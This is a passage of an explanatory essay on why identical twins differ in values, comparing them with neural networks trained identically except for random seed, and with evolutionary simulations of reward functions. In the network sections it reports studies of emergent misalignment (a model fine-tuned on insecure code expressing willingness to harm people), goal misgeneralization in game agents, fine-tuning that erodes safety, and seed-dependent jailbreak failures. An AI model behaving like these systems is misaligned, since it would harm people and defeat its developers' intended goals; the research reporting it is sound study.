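The German sample was small, so the true correlation for security could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.35. But Uzefovsky and colleagues' estimates for Israeli 7-year-olds imply similar correlations, between about 0.29 and 0.47 for three of the four groups of values they studied.

### The part that is measurement error

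Some of the gap isn't real. People misread questions, or hesitate between two answers and pick one almost at random. Twins don't share these slips, so the slips lower their correlation. If we know a questionnaire's reliability, meaning the share of the variation in scores that isn't random error, we can correct for this:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / reliability

With an observed correlation of 0.45 and a reliability of 0.75, the corrected correlation is 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.60. Twins share 45% of the original variation, 25% is error, and the remaining 30% is a real difference between them. The correction reduces the typical gap between twins from 74% to 63% of the gap between strangers. A reliability of 0.75 is realistic for values. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* reports reliabilities of 0.77 for openness to change and 0.75 for conservation across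 17 countries.

When Kandler and colleagues corrected for measurement error, the average share of variation due to the non-shared environment across their eight values fell from 0.65 to 0.50. The share fell more for self-direction (from 0.56 to 0.31) than for security (from 0.85 to 0.77). Error made up about 0.29 of the total variation, so it accounted for nearly half of the average difference between identical twins.

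These reliabilities measure whether a person answers similar questions consistently in one sitting. A boy who has just quarrelled with his best friend might give low ratings to every question about kindness, and higher ones the following week. His answers would be consistent, so his bad mood would still count as a real difference from his brother after the correction. Researchers would have to test the same twins again some weeks later to remove such temporary differences.

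Another study suggests that careless answers don't explain all of the differences. *Phenotypic, genetic and environmental properties of the Portrait Values Questionnaire* examined all 45 pairings of ten values in twins. In 41 of them, the non-shared influences on the two values were correlated. So if one twin cared more than the other about, say, tradition, you could often predict how they would differ on other values. Independent mistakes on separate questions wouldn't produce this pattern, but a passing mood or a habit of choosing high numbers could.

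### Mutations after the embryo splits

Identical twins come from one fertilised egg, but the embryo's cells pick up mutations as they divide. When the embryo splits, each twin starts with a different set of cells. *Clonal dynamics of monozygotic twinning in early human embryogenesis* explains that the twins' genomes therefore can't be perfectly identical.

Estimates of how many mutations separate identical twins vary widely. *Genome Sequencing and Transcriptome Profiling in Twins Discordant for Mayer-Rokitansky-Küster-Hauser Syndrome* describes a study by Jonsson and colleagues of 381 identical pairs, which differed by an average of about 5.2 mutations from early development. The number ranged from zero in some pairs to more than 100 in others. Byrnes cites a study that found about 360 new mutations separating the average pair. These counts depend on how thoroughly researchers read each genome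 and which mutations they include.

Even 360 differences amount to only one in every 8.6 million base pairs, whereas fraternal twins differ at millions of positions. Most variants have tiny effects on behaviour, so a few hundred should make little difference to an average pair's values. Many probably have no effect. In 30 healthy Japanese pairs, *Functional landscape of genome-wide postzygotic somatic mutations between monozygotic twins* found that these mutations were more frequent in parts of the genome that don't code for proteins, although such parts can still affect how active genes are.

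A mutation in an important gene could matter much more. *Post-zygotic genomic changes in glutamate and dopamine pathway genes* proposes this as a possible reason why one identical twin develops schizophrenia and the other doesn't. Dopamine is involved in learning from reward, so a mutation that affects it might also give twins different reward functions. That could explain why a few unusual pairs differ, but hardly why most do. If mutations were a major cause, pairs with many of them should differ much more in their values than pairs with none.

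### Differences in upbringing and experience

According to Byrnes's summary of a 2000 review by Eric Turkheimer and Mary Waldron, researchers could not statistically distinguish the effect of any of the factors it covered from zero. These were differences in how parents, siblings, peers and teachers treated children from the same family, as well as birth order and age spacing. Different experiences are the obvious explanation for why twins differ, since one may be the parents' favourite, get the better teacher or fall in with more rebellious friends.

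Later research doesn't entirely support this. *Differences in Parenting Behavior are Systematic Sources of the Non-shared Environment* studied over 400 identical pairs in each of three age groups and concluded that differences in parenting contribute to twins' emotional and behavioural problems. But the result may depend on who describes the parenting. Parents' descriptions of how they treated one twin and the other correlated at 0.86 to 0.94 in most cases, while the twins' descriptions correlated at 0.37 to 0.61. Perhaps the twins noticed differences that their parents overlooked or preferred not to report. Or an unhappy twin may have remembered more criticism, in which case the unhappiness would explain the report of bad parenting, not the reverse. The study also concerned problem behaviour, which is quite different from values.

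Experience can still affect people's values when studies find no average effect. Turkheimer and Waldron reviewed effects that researchers can measure and that work in the same direction in most people, but many experiences may not have such effects. Suppose that 40% of people lose a close relative in childhood, and that the loss makes half of them 5 points more religious and the other half 5 points less religious. Bereaved people would be as religious as everyone else on average, so comparing averages would show no effect. Yet bereavement would add 0.4 × 5² = 10 to the variance, which is 10% of the total if that total is 100.

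Luck is also hard to measure. In an example Byrnes takes from another writer, twins have similar groups of friends, but one twin's friend happens to introduce that twin to a wonderful job and a future spouse. A questionnaire about friendship would record almost no difference between the twins. Kandler and colleagues add that siblings may interpret the same parental influence differently. For example, a strict father might convince one son that rules matter and the other that they are unfair.

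Turkheimer has suggested using the non-shared environment to measure how much freedom people have over a trait. Morris (2025), in *Behavioral Genetics and Human Agency*, objects that this part of the variation is only what remains after researchers subtract the effects of genes and family, and that things outside a person's control can make twins differ. This seems right, since a twin might lose her faith after an accident she didn't choose, or answer a survey differently because of a mood she didn't choose.

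### Genetically identical animals

Mutations and measured experiences leave much of the difference unexplained. The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell (2022), in *Developmental noise is an overlooked contributor to innate variation in psychological traits*, argues that chance in brain development also causes variation, alongside genes and environment. Gene activity fluctuates at random inside each cell, and a small fluctuation early in development can change how parts of the brain connect. In a review of Mitchell's book on the subject, Bishop (2019) notes that people often attribute differences between identical twins to their experiences when chance at a very early stage could be enough to cause them.

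Researchers can't raise human twins in identical rooms to test this, but they can come close with animals. Pea aphids, for example, can clone themselves. According to Honegger (2017), when cloned sisters experience the same fright, some cling to the plant and others leap off.

In the best-known experiment, *Emergence of individuality in genetically identical mice* (2013), Freund, Brandmaier and colleagues kept forty female mice from one inbred strain together in a large, complex enclosure for three months. According to *Behavior Testing in Rodents*, by the end the mice differed more from one another in how much they explored than they had at the beginning. *Social Determinants of Inter-Individual Variability and Vulnerability* adds that the mice that covered more territory grew more new nerve cells in the hippocampus. We can't tell whether roaming made the cells grow or whether mice with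 more new cells roamed more.

*Individual behavioral trajectories shape whole-brain connectivity in mice* later tracked 38 female mice for 12 weeks and again found growing differences between them. Some kept exploring, while others lost interest as the enclosure became familiar. The researchers compared 15 mice of each kind and left out the eight that fitted neither group, so these may be two ends of a continuous range rather than two types of mouse. *Selective increases in inter-individual variability in response to environmental enrichment* (Körholz, Zocher and colleagues, 2018) compared 40 mice in a complex enclosure with 40 in standard cages, and found that the richer surroundings increased the differences between mice in only some respects.

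Mice in one enclosure can influence one another, though. If one drives another away from the food, both may change their habits permanently. The Amazon molly, a small freshwater fish, lets researchers avoid this problem. The species is entirely female, and each daughter is a clone of her mother. The young need no parental care, so they can live alone from their first day.

Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2017), in *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions*, isolated 31 clonal mollies at birth, 31 after a week in a small group and 32 after four weeks in a small group. At seven weeks of age, each fish swam alone in an open arena four times. Lasting differences between individuals accounted for roughly 30% of the variation in how far the fish swam, even among those isolated at birth. Early time in a group made no detectable difference. The clones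 also varied about as much as ordinary Atlantic mollies, one of their parent species, had varied in a similar test.

In *The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish*, Laskowski, Bierbach and colleagues (2022) photographed 26 isolated clones every three seconds, 11 hours a day, for ten weeks to find out when these differences begin. On the first day, lasting differences between the fish already explained 65% of the variation in their hourly swimming speeds. A fish's speed in the first week predicted its speed in the tenth. The differences also grew over time, and the fish became more predictable from week to week.

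Simple accumulation can produce much the same growing differences that researchers often take as a sign of feedback, in which a fast fish has experiences that make it faster still. Suppose that a random event each week makes each fish slightly faster or slower, and that each change is permanent. After four weeks, their speeds would be spread twice as widely as after one. Speeds in weeks 1 and 6 would correlate at √(1/6), or about 0.41, and speeds in weeks 5 and 10 at √(5/10), or about 0.71. So the fish would drift apart and each one's speed would become more predictable without any feedback, and the same might be true of human values.

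Gallagher, Perkes and colleagues (2026), in *Born This Way*, repeated the experiment with 107 clones over four weeks and exposed about half of them to the smell of a predator. The exposed fish swam more slowly and stayed closer to their refuge, but they differed from one another as much as the unexposed fish did. The researchers conclude that individuality begins before birth, but their evidence doesn't show this for refuge use. Lasting differences between the fish were small at first and explained more than half of the variation in refuge use only by the fourth week, so they could have arisen from small chance events in the tanks. The fact that stress didn't change the size of these differences doesn't show when they began.

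The evidence for an influence before birth is stronger for swimming speed than for refuge use. The identity of a fish's mother explained 66% of the variation in speed, while differences between daughters of the same mother explained only 6%. For refuge use, the figures were 2% and 27%. Because the mothers were also clones, they must have differed in something other than their genes, such as the hormones or nutrients they passed on. The earlier study of 26 fish found no sign of such an effect, which is a reason to be careful with small samples.

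Human twins share a mother and a pregnancy, so an influence like the one on swimming speed would mostly make them more alike. Refuge use is the better comparison for human twins, because nearly all the lasting differences in it were between sisters from the same mother.

Fruit flies provide the clearest link between chance and the brain. Flies with the same genes differ, for example, in whether they tend to turn left or right and in how strongly light attracts them, according to *Reproductive individuality of clonal fish raised in near-identical environments*. *A neurodevelopmental origin of behavioral individuality in the drosophila visual system* (Linneweber, Andriatsilavo and colleagues, 2020) traces one such difference to a group of nerve cells in the fly's visual system. These cells connect somewhat differently on the left and right sides of the brain, and the size of this difference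 varies from fly to fly but is not heritable. Flies with more lopsided wiring were better at heading steadily towards an object. When the researchers silenced the cells, the wiring no longer predicted the flies' behavior, and when they made the wiring more lopsided, the flies headed towards objects more accurately.

Experiments like this are rare. Bassem Hassan, one of the researchers, told Quanta Magazine (2020) that random variation is much harder to manipulate than genes or surroundings, which makes it harder to prove that such variation causes a difference in behaviour. None of these animals has values in the sense of principles it endorses. How much a mouse explores may reflect something like a learning parameter, but a fly's aim and a fish's speed show only that chance can produce lasting differences in behaviour.

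### Different luck or different rewards?

Chance could make identical twins' values differ in two ways. The twins may have the same reward function but learn different things by chance, or chance differences in brain development may have given them different reward functions before they learned anything.

The model of the party and the library shows why twin correlations can't be used to determine which is true. In the original version, identical twins have the same reward weights, but one agent in ten has a bad first visit. As a result, twins end up in different places in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of pairs. Now suppose that nobody has a bad first visit, but that in one agent in ten an accident of development reverses the inherited weights before birth. Every agent now chooses the place it finds more rewarding. Twins still end up in different places in 18% of pairs, and their choices correlate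 at 0.64, as before.

The heritability of the choice is also 0.64 in both versions. But in the second version, innate reward weights determine every agent's choice, and heritability measures only part of their influence because the weights are no longer entirely genetic. If human brains develop like this, heritability understates how much a person's values depend on what they were born with.

Theory gives reasons to expect that luck matters. *Noisy information about the environment* describes mathematical models in which individuals gradually adjust to their surroundings using imperfect cues. In these models, individuals with the same genes and surroundings can still develop very differently because they happen to receive different cues. *Individual Differences in Developmental Plasticity May Result From Stochastic Sampling* proposes that such chance differences may even explain why some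 people are more sensitive to their environment than others.

More experience would help separate the two explanations. If a twin avoids libraries only because of one bad visit, a few good visits should change her mind, and she should become more like her sister. If she was born liking quiet less, she will try the library again and leave. So differences due to luck should shrink as twins grow older and try more ways of living, provided they keep learning, while differences in innate rewards should persist. Researchers could follow identical twins for decades to see which happens, testing them several times at each age to average out temporary moods. An even better test would be to introduce both twins to something new and record how much each enjoys it.

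A chance bad experience at one church might put a twin off that church, or off religion, without changing her taste for order elsewhere. But if she differs from her twin in how rewarding she finds order, her views on family, work and politics should differ too. Twins' differences are correlated in 41 of 45 pairings of values, which is weak evidence for a difference in what they find rewarding, since one important friendship could also change several values at once.

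Researchers could also measure rewards before there has been much time to learn. They could record how strongly newborn identical twins respond to sweet tastes, touch or faces, then check decades later whether differences in those responses predict differences in what the twins value. Newborns' responses vary from hour to hour, so this would take many measurements of each child. A study of clonal fish would be quicker. Researchers could measure how strongly each fish responds to food or company on its first day, then assign good and bad experiences at random.

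Both explanations seem likely to be partly true. The flies show that innate wiring can differ without any genetic difference, but nobody has shown this for the circuits that produce reward in people. Luck probably matters most for rare commitments. Luck is much easier to isolate in artificial learners, because researchers can give two of them the same reward function and change only the random seed.

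## Why identically trained networks can behave differently

Training a neural network involves chance. The network's connections start with random strengths, called weights, and the training program shuffles the examples. A network that learns from reward also tries some actions at random. The computer generates all these random choices from one number, the random seed. Researchers can produce networks that are a little like identical twins by changing the seed and keeping the data, reward function and program the same. Such networks often score almost equally on ordinary tests but behave very differently in unfamiliar situations.

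### Many solutions to one training signal

Suppose a simple learner plays a video game in which a coin always lies at the right-hand end of the level. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the coin, and it predicts reward from two cues:

predicted reward = (coin weight × coin) + (end weight × end)

Each cue counts as 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent. During training the two cues always appear together, so any pair of weights that adds up to 1 predicts the reward perfectly. The usual learning rule changes both weights by the same amount, which preserves the initial difference between them. If the coin weight starts at 0.4 and the end weight at 0, they finish at 0.7 and 0.3. If the starting weights are swapped, they finish at 0.3 and 0.7. Both learners play identically as long as the coin stays at the end. When someone moves it to the middle, the first learner goes for the coin and the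 second runs past it.

The usual name for this problem, underspecification, comes from *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020). A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on the standard test but behave differently outside it.

The best-known demonstration uses BERT, a language model that Google had already trained on a large amount of text. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, training each one further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All copies began with the same BERT weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of a small final layer. On the standard test, their accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and two copies gave the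 same answer 93.1% of the time on average. The researchers then tested the copies on sentence pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first doesn't imply the second. Accuracy on pairs of this kind ranged from 0% to 66.2%, where guessing would give 50%.

The weak copies seem to have learned to answer yes whenever the first sentence contains all the words of the second. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later research found that the copies that used this shortcut and those that used grammar lie in separate regions of low training error. A little more training would therefore probably not turn one kind into the other.

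Chance matters less when a network's design already favours one solution. McCoy and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with six types of network, each trained 100 times on examples that fitted two rules equally well. Some types learned the same rule every time, while for others the rule varied from run to run.

In deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network learns from reward, even ordinary performance can depend heavily on the seed. An early lucky action changes what the agent meets next, so small differences can grow. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) compared runs of a single algorithm on a simulated running animal and found that the averages of two groups of five runs could differ so much that they seemed to come from different algorithms. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) recounts a similar result from *Deep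 Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017). The 2017 paper also found that none of the papers it reviewed had used more than five seeds, so some published improvements may have been luck.

### Wrong goals from a correct reward

The coin game is a simplified version of an experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else, which was what its designers wanted to reward. The coin was always at the right-hand end during training. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the right-hand end.

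The paper *CoinRun* (2023) reported that a trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, only slightly more often than a baseline agent (55.50%), so the trained agent probably collected most of its coins in passing. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) also replicated this failure. Agents in three separate projects therefore learned much the same wrong goal, so one unlucky seed can't explain it. Running right is probably easier to learn than finding a coin. If agents from every seed make the same mistake, comparing seeds can't reveal it, just as twin studies can't detect what all people have in common. More varied training helped. Agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could later find it anywhere, although the reward function had not changed.

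### Repeated runs of language models

Language models first learn to predict text in a long stage called pretraining. Pretraining is expensive, so researchers have rarely repeated it. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) assembled 50 runs of small models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Forty-eight of the runs had typical accuracy for their size. The other two, both among the largest models, had sudden jumps in training error.

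Networks trained from different seeds can reach similar accuracy but give different answers. On multiple-choice science questions, agreement between seeds settled at about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Measures of gender bias also varied widely between seeds, but van der Wal and colleagues suspect that this reflects unreliable tests more than real differences.

Larger models seem to be less affected by their random seed. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared, throughout pretraining, the predictions of models trained with different seeds. The predictions first became more alike, then diverged sharply. The larger models' predictions then slowly converged again, but the smaller models' never did.

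For some abilities, training runs fall into two separate groups rather than clustering around an average. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks from hundreds of random seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many network sizes, one group of runs succeeded and another failed. The researchers also reset the final layers of Qwen2.5, an open language model, to random values 80 times and trained each version on news text mixed with 10% multiple-choice questions. With 0.5 billion weights, some versions scored near 0% because they never learned the answer format, while the rest scored at least 25%, the level of guessing. All 80 versions learned the format when the model had 1.5 billion weights, and so did all versions of the smaller model when questions made up more than 20% of the data.

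*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) traces these jumps to when a model learns which earlier words to use for a task. This resembles incomplete exploration in people.

### Training that changes conduct broadly

Training a model on a narrow task can change how it behaves on almost every subject. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure computer code, and it then expressed a willingness to harm people when asked about unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

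Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tried the same thing on 12 open models, with two seeds each. They trained one copy on insecure code and a control copy on secure code, had both complete 240 unfinished sentences, and used another model to rate the results from 0 to 10. Two models showed significantly worse conduct than their controls on both seeds, three on only one, and seven on neither. These counts slightly exaggerate the seed's effect. For the largest Llama model, the gap was 0.99 points on one seed and 2.06 on the other, and only the second was significant. That is still a large difference for a change of seed. In DeepSeek-V3.1, which had the strongest effect, the gaps were 3.06 and 4.42.

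Other results suggest that chance affects the size of such changes more than their direction. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned groups of five copies that differed only in their random seeds. The copies became more harmful in every case, and in the most extreme case their scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.82.

*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) found that how often a model shows a trained behaviour inside the training area predicts how often it shows it outside, by nearly the same formula across model families and sizes. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly changed both rates together, as the formula predicts. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) varied the learning schedule to look for runs that learned the narrow task equally well but behaved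 better elsewhere, and found no strong examples. The models in these studies seem to have fewer easily reached ways to generalise from their training signal than BERT did.

### A twin correlation for networks

To compare networks with twins more exactly, researchers can train several recipes several times each. A recipe is everything the designers choose, including the data, reward function and learning settings. Let V_B be the variance between recipes and V_W the variance between runs of the same recipe. Two runs of one recipe share the recipe's effect but not their luck, so their scores correlate at:

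run correlation = V_B / (V_B + V_W)

Statisticians call this an intraclass correlation. The table shows invented scores for three training recipes, each used to train two networks. Each score is the share of political questions on which a network gives the more liberal answer.

| Recipe | First run | Second run | Mean | Variance between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
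| B | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.020 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.000 |

The variance of two runs is half their squared difference. Averaging the last column gives V_W ≈ 0.0083. The three means have a variance of 0.0625. Each mean averages two runs, so luck contributes half of V_W, or 0.0042, to that variance. Subtracting this gives V_B ≈ 0.0583. The run correlation is 0.0583 / (0.0583 + 0.0083), or about 0.88.

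Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide real figures in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* They chose survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans give different answers, and made 11 sets of training examples in which the share of Democratic answers rose from 0% to 100%. After fine-tuning on these sets, one Llama model's scores for siding with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. The standard deviation between seeds was typically 0.042, which gives V_W ≈ 0.0018. If the 11 scores were evenly spread, V_B would be about 0.11 and the run correlation about 0.98.

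Like heritability, the run correlation describes a particular population. It is so high here because the researchers deliberately used extreme recipes. If all developers instead aimed for political balance, and their recipes' average scores had a standard deviation of only 0.04, the run correlation would be 0.0016 / (0.0016 + 0.0018), or about 0.47, even though luck would contribute the same variance as before.

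Faults in the test also affect the scores. When Liu and colleagues listed the answer options in reverse order, the effect of the training data usually reversed too. The models had apparently learned to prefer certain option numbers, so their scores only partly reflected politics.

Random error in the test can also make identically trained networks appear to differ. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each. The smaller model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, but this would fall to an estimated 0.21 points with an unlimited supply of similar questions. Real differences between runs therefore made up (0.21 / 0.80)², or about 7%, of the variance. For the larger model, the standard deviations were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so real differences made up about 86% of the variance.

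Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) applied the twin design to models' refusals of harmful requests in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They trained 150 models, using 25 pretraining data sets, three pretraining seeds per data set, and two safety-training seeds per pretraining run. The data set explained 49% of the variation in how often models failed to refuse, the pretraining run 32%, and the safety-training seed 19%. Failure rates therefore correlate at 0.49 between models that share only a data set, and at 0.81 between models that also share a pretraining run. The correlation of 0.49 is similar to a typical one for human twins, but its interval runs from 0.12 to 0.70, and a different choice of data sets would change it.

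Models that share only a training recipe are a better counterpart to identical twins than models that share a pretraining run. Chang and colleagues call the second kind identical twins, but those models share nearly all their experience and everything they learned from it, so they are more like copies of one adult who then take slightly different courses.

The researchers also repeated one pretraining run with its original seed. The new model was hardly more similar to the first in which requests it refused than a model with a different seed was. Two repeats on the same kind of hardware also differed, because processors don't always do a calculation in exactly the same way. The seed therefore doesn't fully determine how a model turns out, and these tiny variations roughly correspond to the chance events in a twin's brain development.

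How much networks vary depends on which stages of training use different random seeds. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) uses the intraclass correlation to evaluate methods that make a network forget part of its training data. For many methods, results depended considerably on the seed of the original training, so repeating only the forgetting stage would miss much of the variation.

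Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, ran an experiment similar to an adoption study. They fine-tuned two pretrained models on each of two instruction data sets, with three seeds, and measured 32 cognitive biases, such as giving different answers when only the wording of a choice changes. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data. The strength of some biases varied considerably between seeds, but averaging over seeds gave a more stable pattern. The two pretrained models differed in both architecture and pretraining data, so the experiment can't separate the effect of architecture, which corresponds to genes, from that of pretraining data, which corresponds to early upbringing.

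### Do large models converge?

Large models seem to have similar preferences, even when different companies trained them. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had models choose between pairs of outcomes. They then fitted a utility function to the choices, giving each outcome a number that predicts them. Larger models chose more consistently, and the preferences of more capable models were more alike. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) found that all 21 leading models it tested gave answers that favoured secular and self-expressive values, whereas people disagree widely about these values even within the United States.

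This is good evidence that different seeds need not lead to different answers on familiar subjects. But it is a poor test of the seed's effect, since researchers usually have only one run of each commercial model. Much of the similarity probably comes from the data, because companies train on a lot of the same public text and then tune their models for similar users.

A model's stated preferences also depend on its deployment context. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), changing that context shifted preferences far more than rewording questions did. Overall rankings of 50 outcomes stayed mostly stable, but the rates at which models traded one outcome against another changed by large factors. Two models that agree in one context may therefore disagree in another.

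*Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared 25 reward models, which are networks that learn from human judgements to score another model's answers. They performed about equally well on familiar data but disagreed on unfamiliar data, especially if their pretraining used different random seeds. A language model trained with one of them became closely fitted to that reward model's particular preferences. When a reward function is learned, chance can affect both the reward function and what a system learns from it.

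### How far the comparison with twins holds

*A neural network walks into a lab* (2020) suggested retraining one network many times to model the differences between people. The copies could differ in their initial weights, their experience, or how much they explore. Most seed experiments vary only the initial weights and the order of the data, so every copy learns from the same examples. People, even siblings, have different experiences, and their choices affect what happens to them next.

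Networks that learn from their own actions are closer to this and might diverge more, but the evidence from Liu and colleagues is mixed. In two of their three models, scores varied more between seeds when training ended with reinforcement learning on the model's own answers (a standard deviation of 0.064) than when the model only learned to imitate examples (0.033 and 0.023). In the third, scores varied less with reinforcement learning (0.025 compared with 0.042).

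Human twins may also diverge less than networks do. The genome supplies more structure than random initial weights do, and other people often correct a child who draws a strange conclusion. We don't know which of these differences matters most, so we can't use the spread between network runs to estimate how much of the difference between human twins is due to chance.

Networks also have no equivalent of fraternal twins, because nobody can say that two training recipes share half of what matters, so the twin formulas can't be applied to them. Researchers can use a better method with networks, changing one part of the recipe at a time and training again.

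Developers can discard failed training runs, choose the network they prefer from the rest and copy it millions of times, so the networks people use are not a random sample of runs. All the copies share the same chance effects of training, whereas chance affects each human twin separately. A survey of released models therefore can't show how much the outcome of a training recipe depends on chance.

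Despite these differences, two learners with the same reward function, learning rule and data can learn different rules for behaviour, so a disagreement between identical twins doesn't have to come from a hidden difference in their genes, home or innate rewards. The BERT experiment also shows that two learners can agree on thousands of ordinary questions and still disagree about an unusual one. Similarly, twins with the same score on an honesty questionnaire might behave differently when they face a temptation new to both.

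## Evolution as a designer of reward functions

If Byrnes is right, natural selection acted on people as an outer optimizer, a process that selects the reward function or learning rule a learner then uses to learn. Researchers can't rerun human evolution to see which reward functions it favors, but they can simulate small versions of it, where they know every agent's reward function and can count its meals or offspring.

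David Ackley and Michael Littman reported an early simulation of this kind in *Interactions between learning and evolution* (1991). Their creatures had to find food and avoid predators, and each inherited two neural networks. One network rated the creature's situation and stayed the same for life. The other selected actions and changed with experience, making an action more likely if the first network's rating rose afterwards. Natural selection, rather than a human designer, shaped what the first network rated highly, because creatures passed on their genes only if they survived long enough to reproduce. Populations that both evolved and learned did better than those that only evolved or only learned.

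### The optimal reward problem

The 1991 simulation showed that selection can produce useful judgements, but it came without a general account of what makes one reward function better than another. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, proposed one. In their sense, an optimal reward function is the one that makes a given limited learner score highest on a separate measure of success. For an animal, that measure is fitness, its success in reproducing. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, later wrote the problem as a formula, which in slightly simplified notation is:

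r* = arg max over r in R of 𝔼[F(h)], with M ~ P and h ~ ⟨A(r), M⟩

A is the learner, including how it learns and all its limits. R is the set of reward functions it could have, and r is one of them, so A(r) is the learner equipped with r. M is an environment, and P gives the probability of being born into each one. The angle brackets stand for the learner living in that environment, and h is the resulting history of everything the learner observes and does in its lifetime. F(h) is the fitness of that history. 𝔼 is the average over many environments and many lives, because luck can make two lives in the same environment differ. "Arg max" picks the reward function with the highest average, which is called r*.

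Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all environments are wet and half are dry. Learners with one reward function have 10 offspring in wet environments and 2 in dry ones, an average of 6. Learners with a second reward function have 7 in both. The second is optimal because its average is higher, even though the first does better in wet environments.

The learner never observes F and tries only to get reward. One candidate for r is always a fitness-based reward, which rewards fitness itself, for example 1 for each child born and 0 for everything else. The optimal reward function can't do worse than this candidate, but it may do better.

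### Why reward an agent for drinking?

The 2009 paper tested this on a grid of 36 squares, divided by walls into four rooms. Food was always available in one corner and water in another. Their locations varied between environments but stayed the same throughout an agent's life of 75,000 steps. An agent could move, eat or drink. Eating satisfied its hunger for one step, and each such step added 1 to its fitness. Drinking added nothing to its fitness, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat, and after a drink, thirst returned with a probability of 0.1 at each step.

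The agents learned much like the woman choosing lunch, except that each estimate also included the rewards expected later, discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step. Their reward could depend only on whether they were hungry and whether they were thirsty. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions of this kind, running each in many environments and with several learning rates and levels of exploration. This was the winner:

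| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Agents are hungry most of the time, so the top row matters most. In that row, thirst lowers the reward by 0.04 per step, although it has no direct effect on fitness. Every reward function that outperformed the best fitness-based one penalised thirst in this way. Without the penalty, drinking brings no reward, and an agent has to discover that it allows eating some steps later on the other side of the grid. With the penalty, drinking improves the reward immediately, and the agent soon learns to walk back and forth between water and food.

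The size of the penalty was critical. A drink keeps thirst from returning for ten steps on average, so it spares the agent about 10 × 0.04 = 0.4 in penalties, slightly less than the agent gains from a meal when it isn't thirsty (0.5 + 0.01 = 0.51). If the penalty were ten times larger, a drink would be worth about 4, and the agent would have little reason to leave the water. Under some of the other reward functions in the search, agents were free of thirst far more often than under the winning one, but they ate too rarely.

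Among the fitness-based reward functions, the best gave a small negative reward for being hungry, while those that gave 0 did very badly. Agents began with estimates close to 0 for every action. If hunger brings a negative reward, the estimates for familiar actions soon fall below 0, so untried actions look better and the agent explores. A reward function can therefore improve learning without rewarding any additional outcome.

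### Opening empty boxes

In another experiment, the same grid contained two boxes in different corners. A closed box held food. When an agent opened it, the box stayed half-open for one step, and the food escaped unless the agent ate it during that step. An open box closed again with probability 0.1 at each step. Each meal added 1 to fitness. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions, which could depend on hunger and on the state of the two boxes.

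In one condition, food was available throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In the other, agents lived for 20,000 steps, but the boxes were empty for the first half, so no agent could gain fitness during that time.

The best reward function for this second condition gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was half-open and −0.05 otherwise. After a meal it gave 0.5 if both boxes were open and 0.3 if only one was. The agent learned to open empty boxes because a half-open box gave the smallest penalty it could get while hungry. When food appeared, it had already learned to reach and open both boxes. An agent with the best fitness-based reward had to learn this from step 10,000 onwards. It also tended to stay beside one box and wait for it to close, which took ten steps on average, although in most environments it could have reached the other box sooner.

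Singh and colleagues compare opening the boxes to play. Monkeys will work on mechanical puzzles for hours without being fed, and hungry rats will sometimes explore a new place before they eat. Children explore so soon after birth that they can hardly have learned to do so from the food that followed. If exploring usually helped animals survive later, selection could have made it rewarding in itself. On this account, there is no sharp boundary between an innate liking for food and one for play. Both were useful in many environments, but play contributes to reproduction less directly.

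These experiments show that such rewards can be optimal, not that human rewards are. The researchers chose which features a reward function could depend on, and they set the boxes to close at a rate that made running between them worthwhile. A genome also has to build a circuit that detects whatever it rewards, which is easy for thirst but may be impossible for an abstract idea.

### Different learners need different rewards

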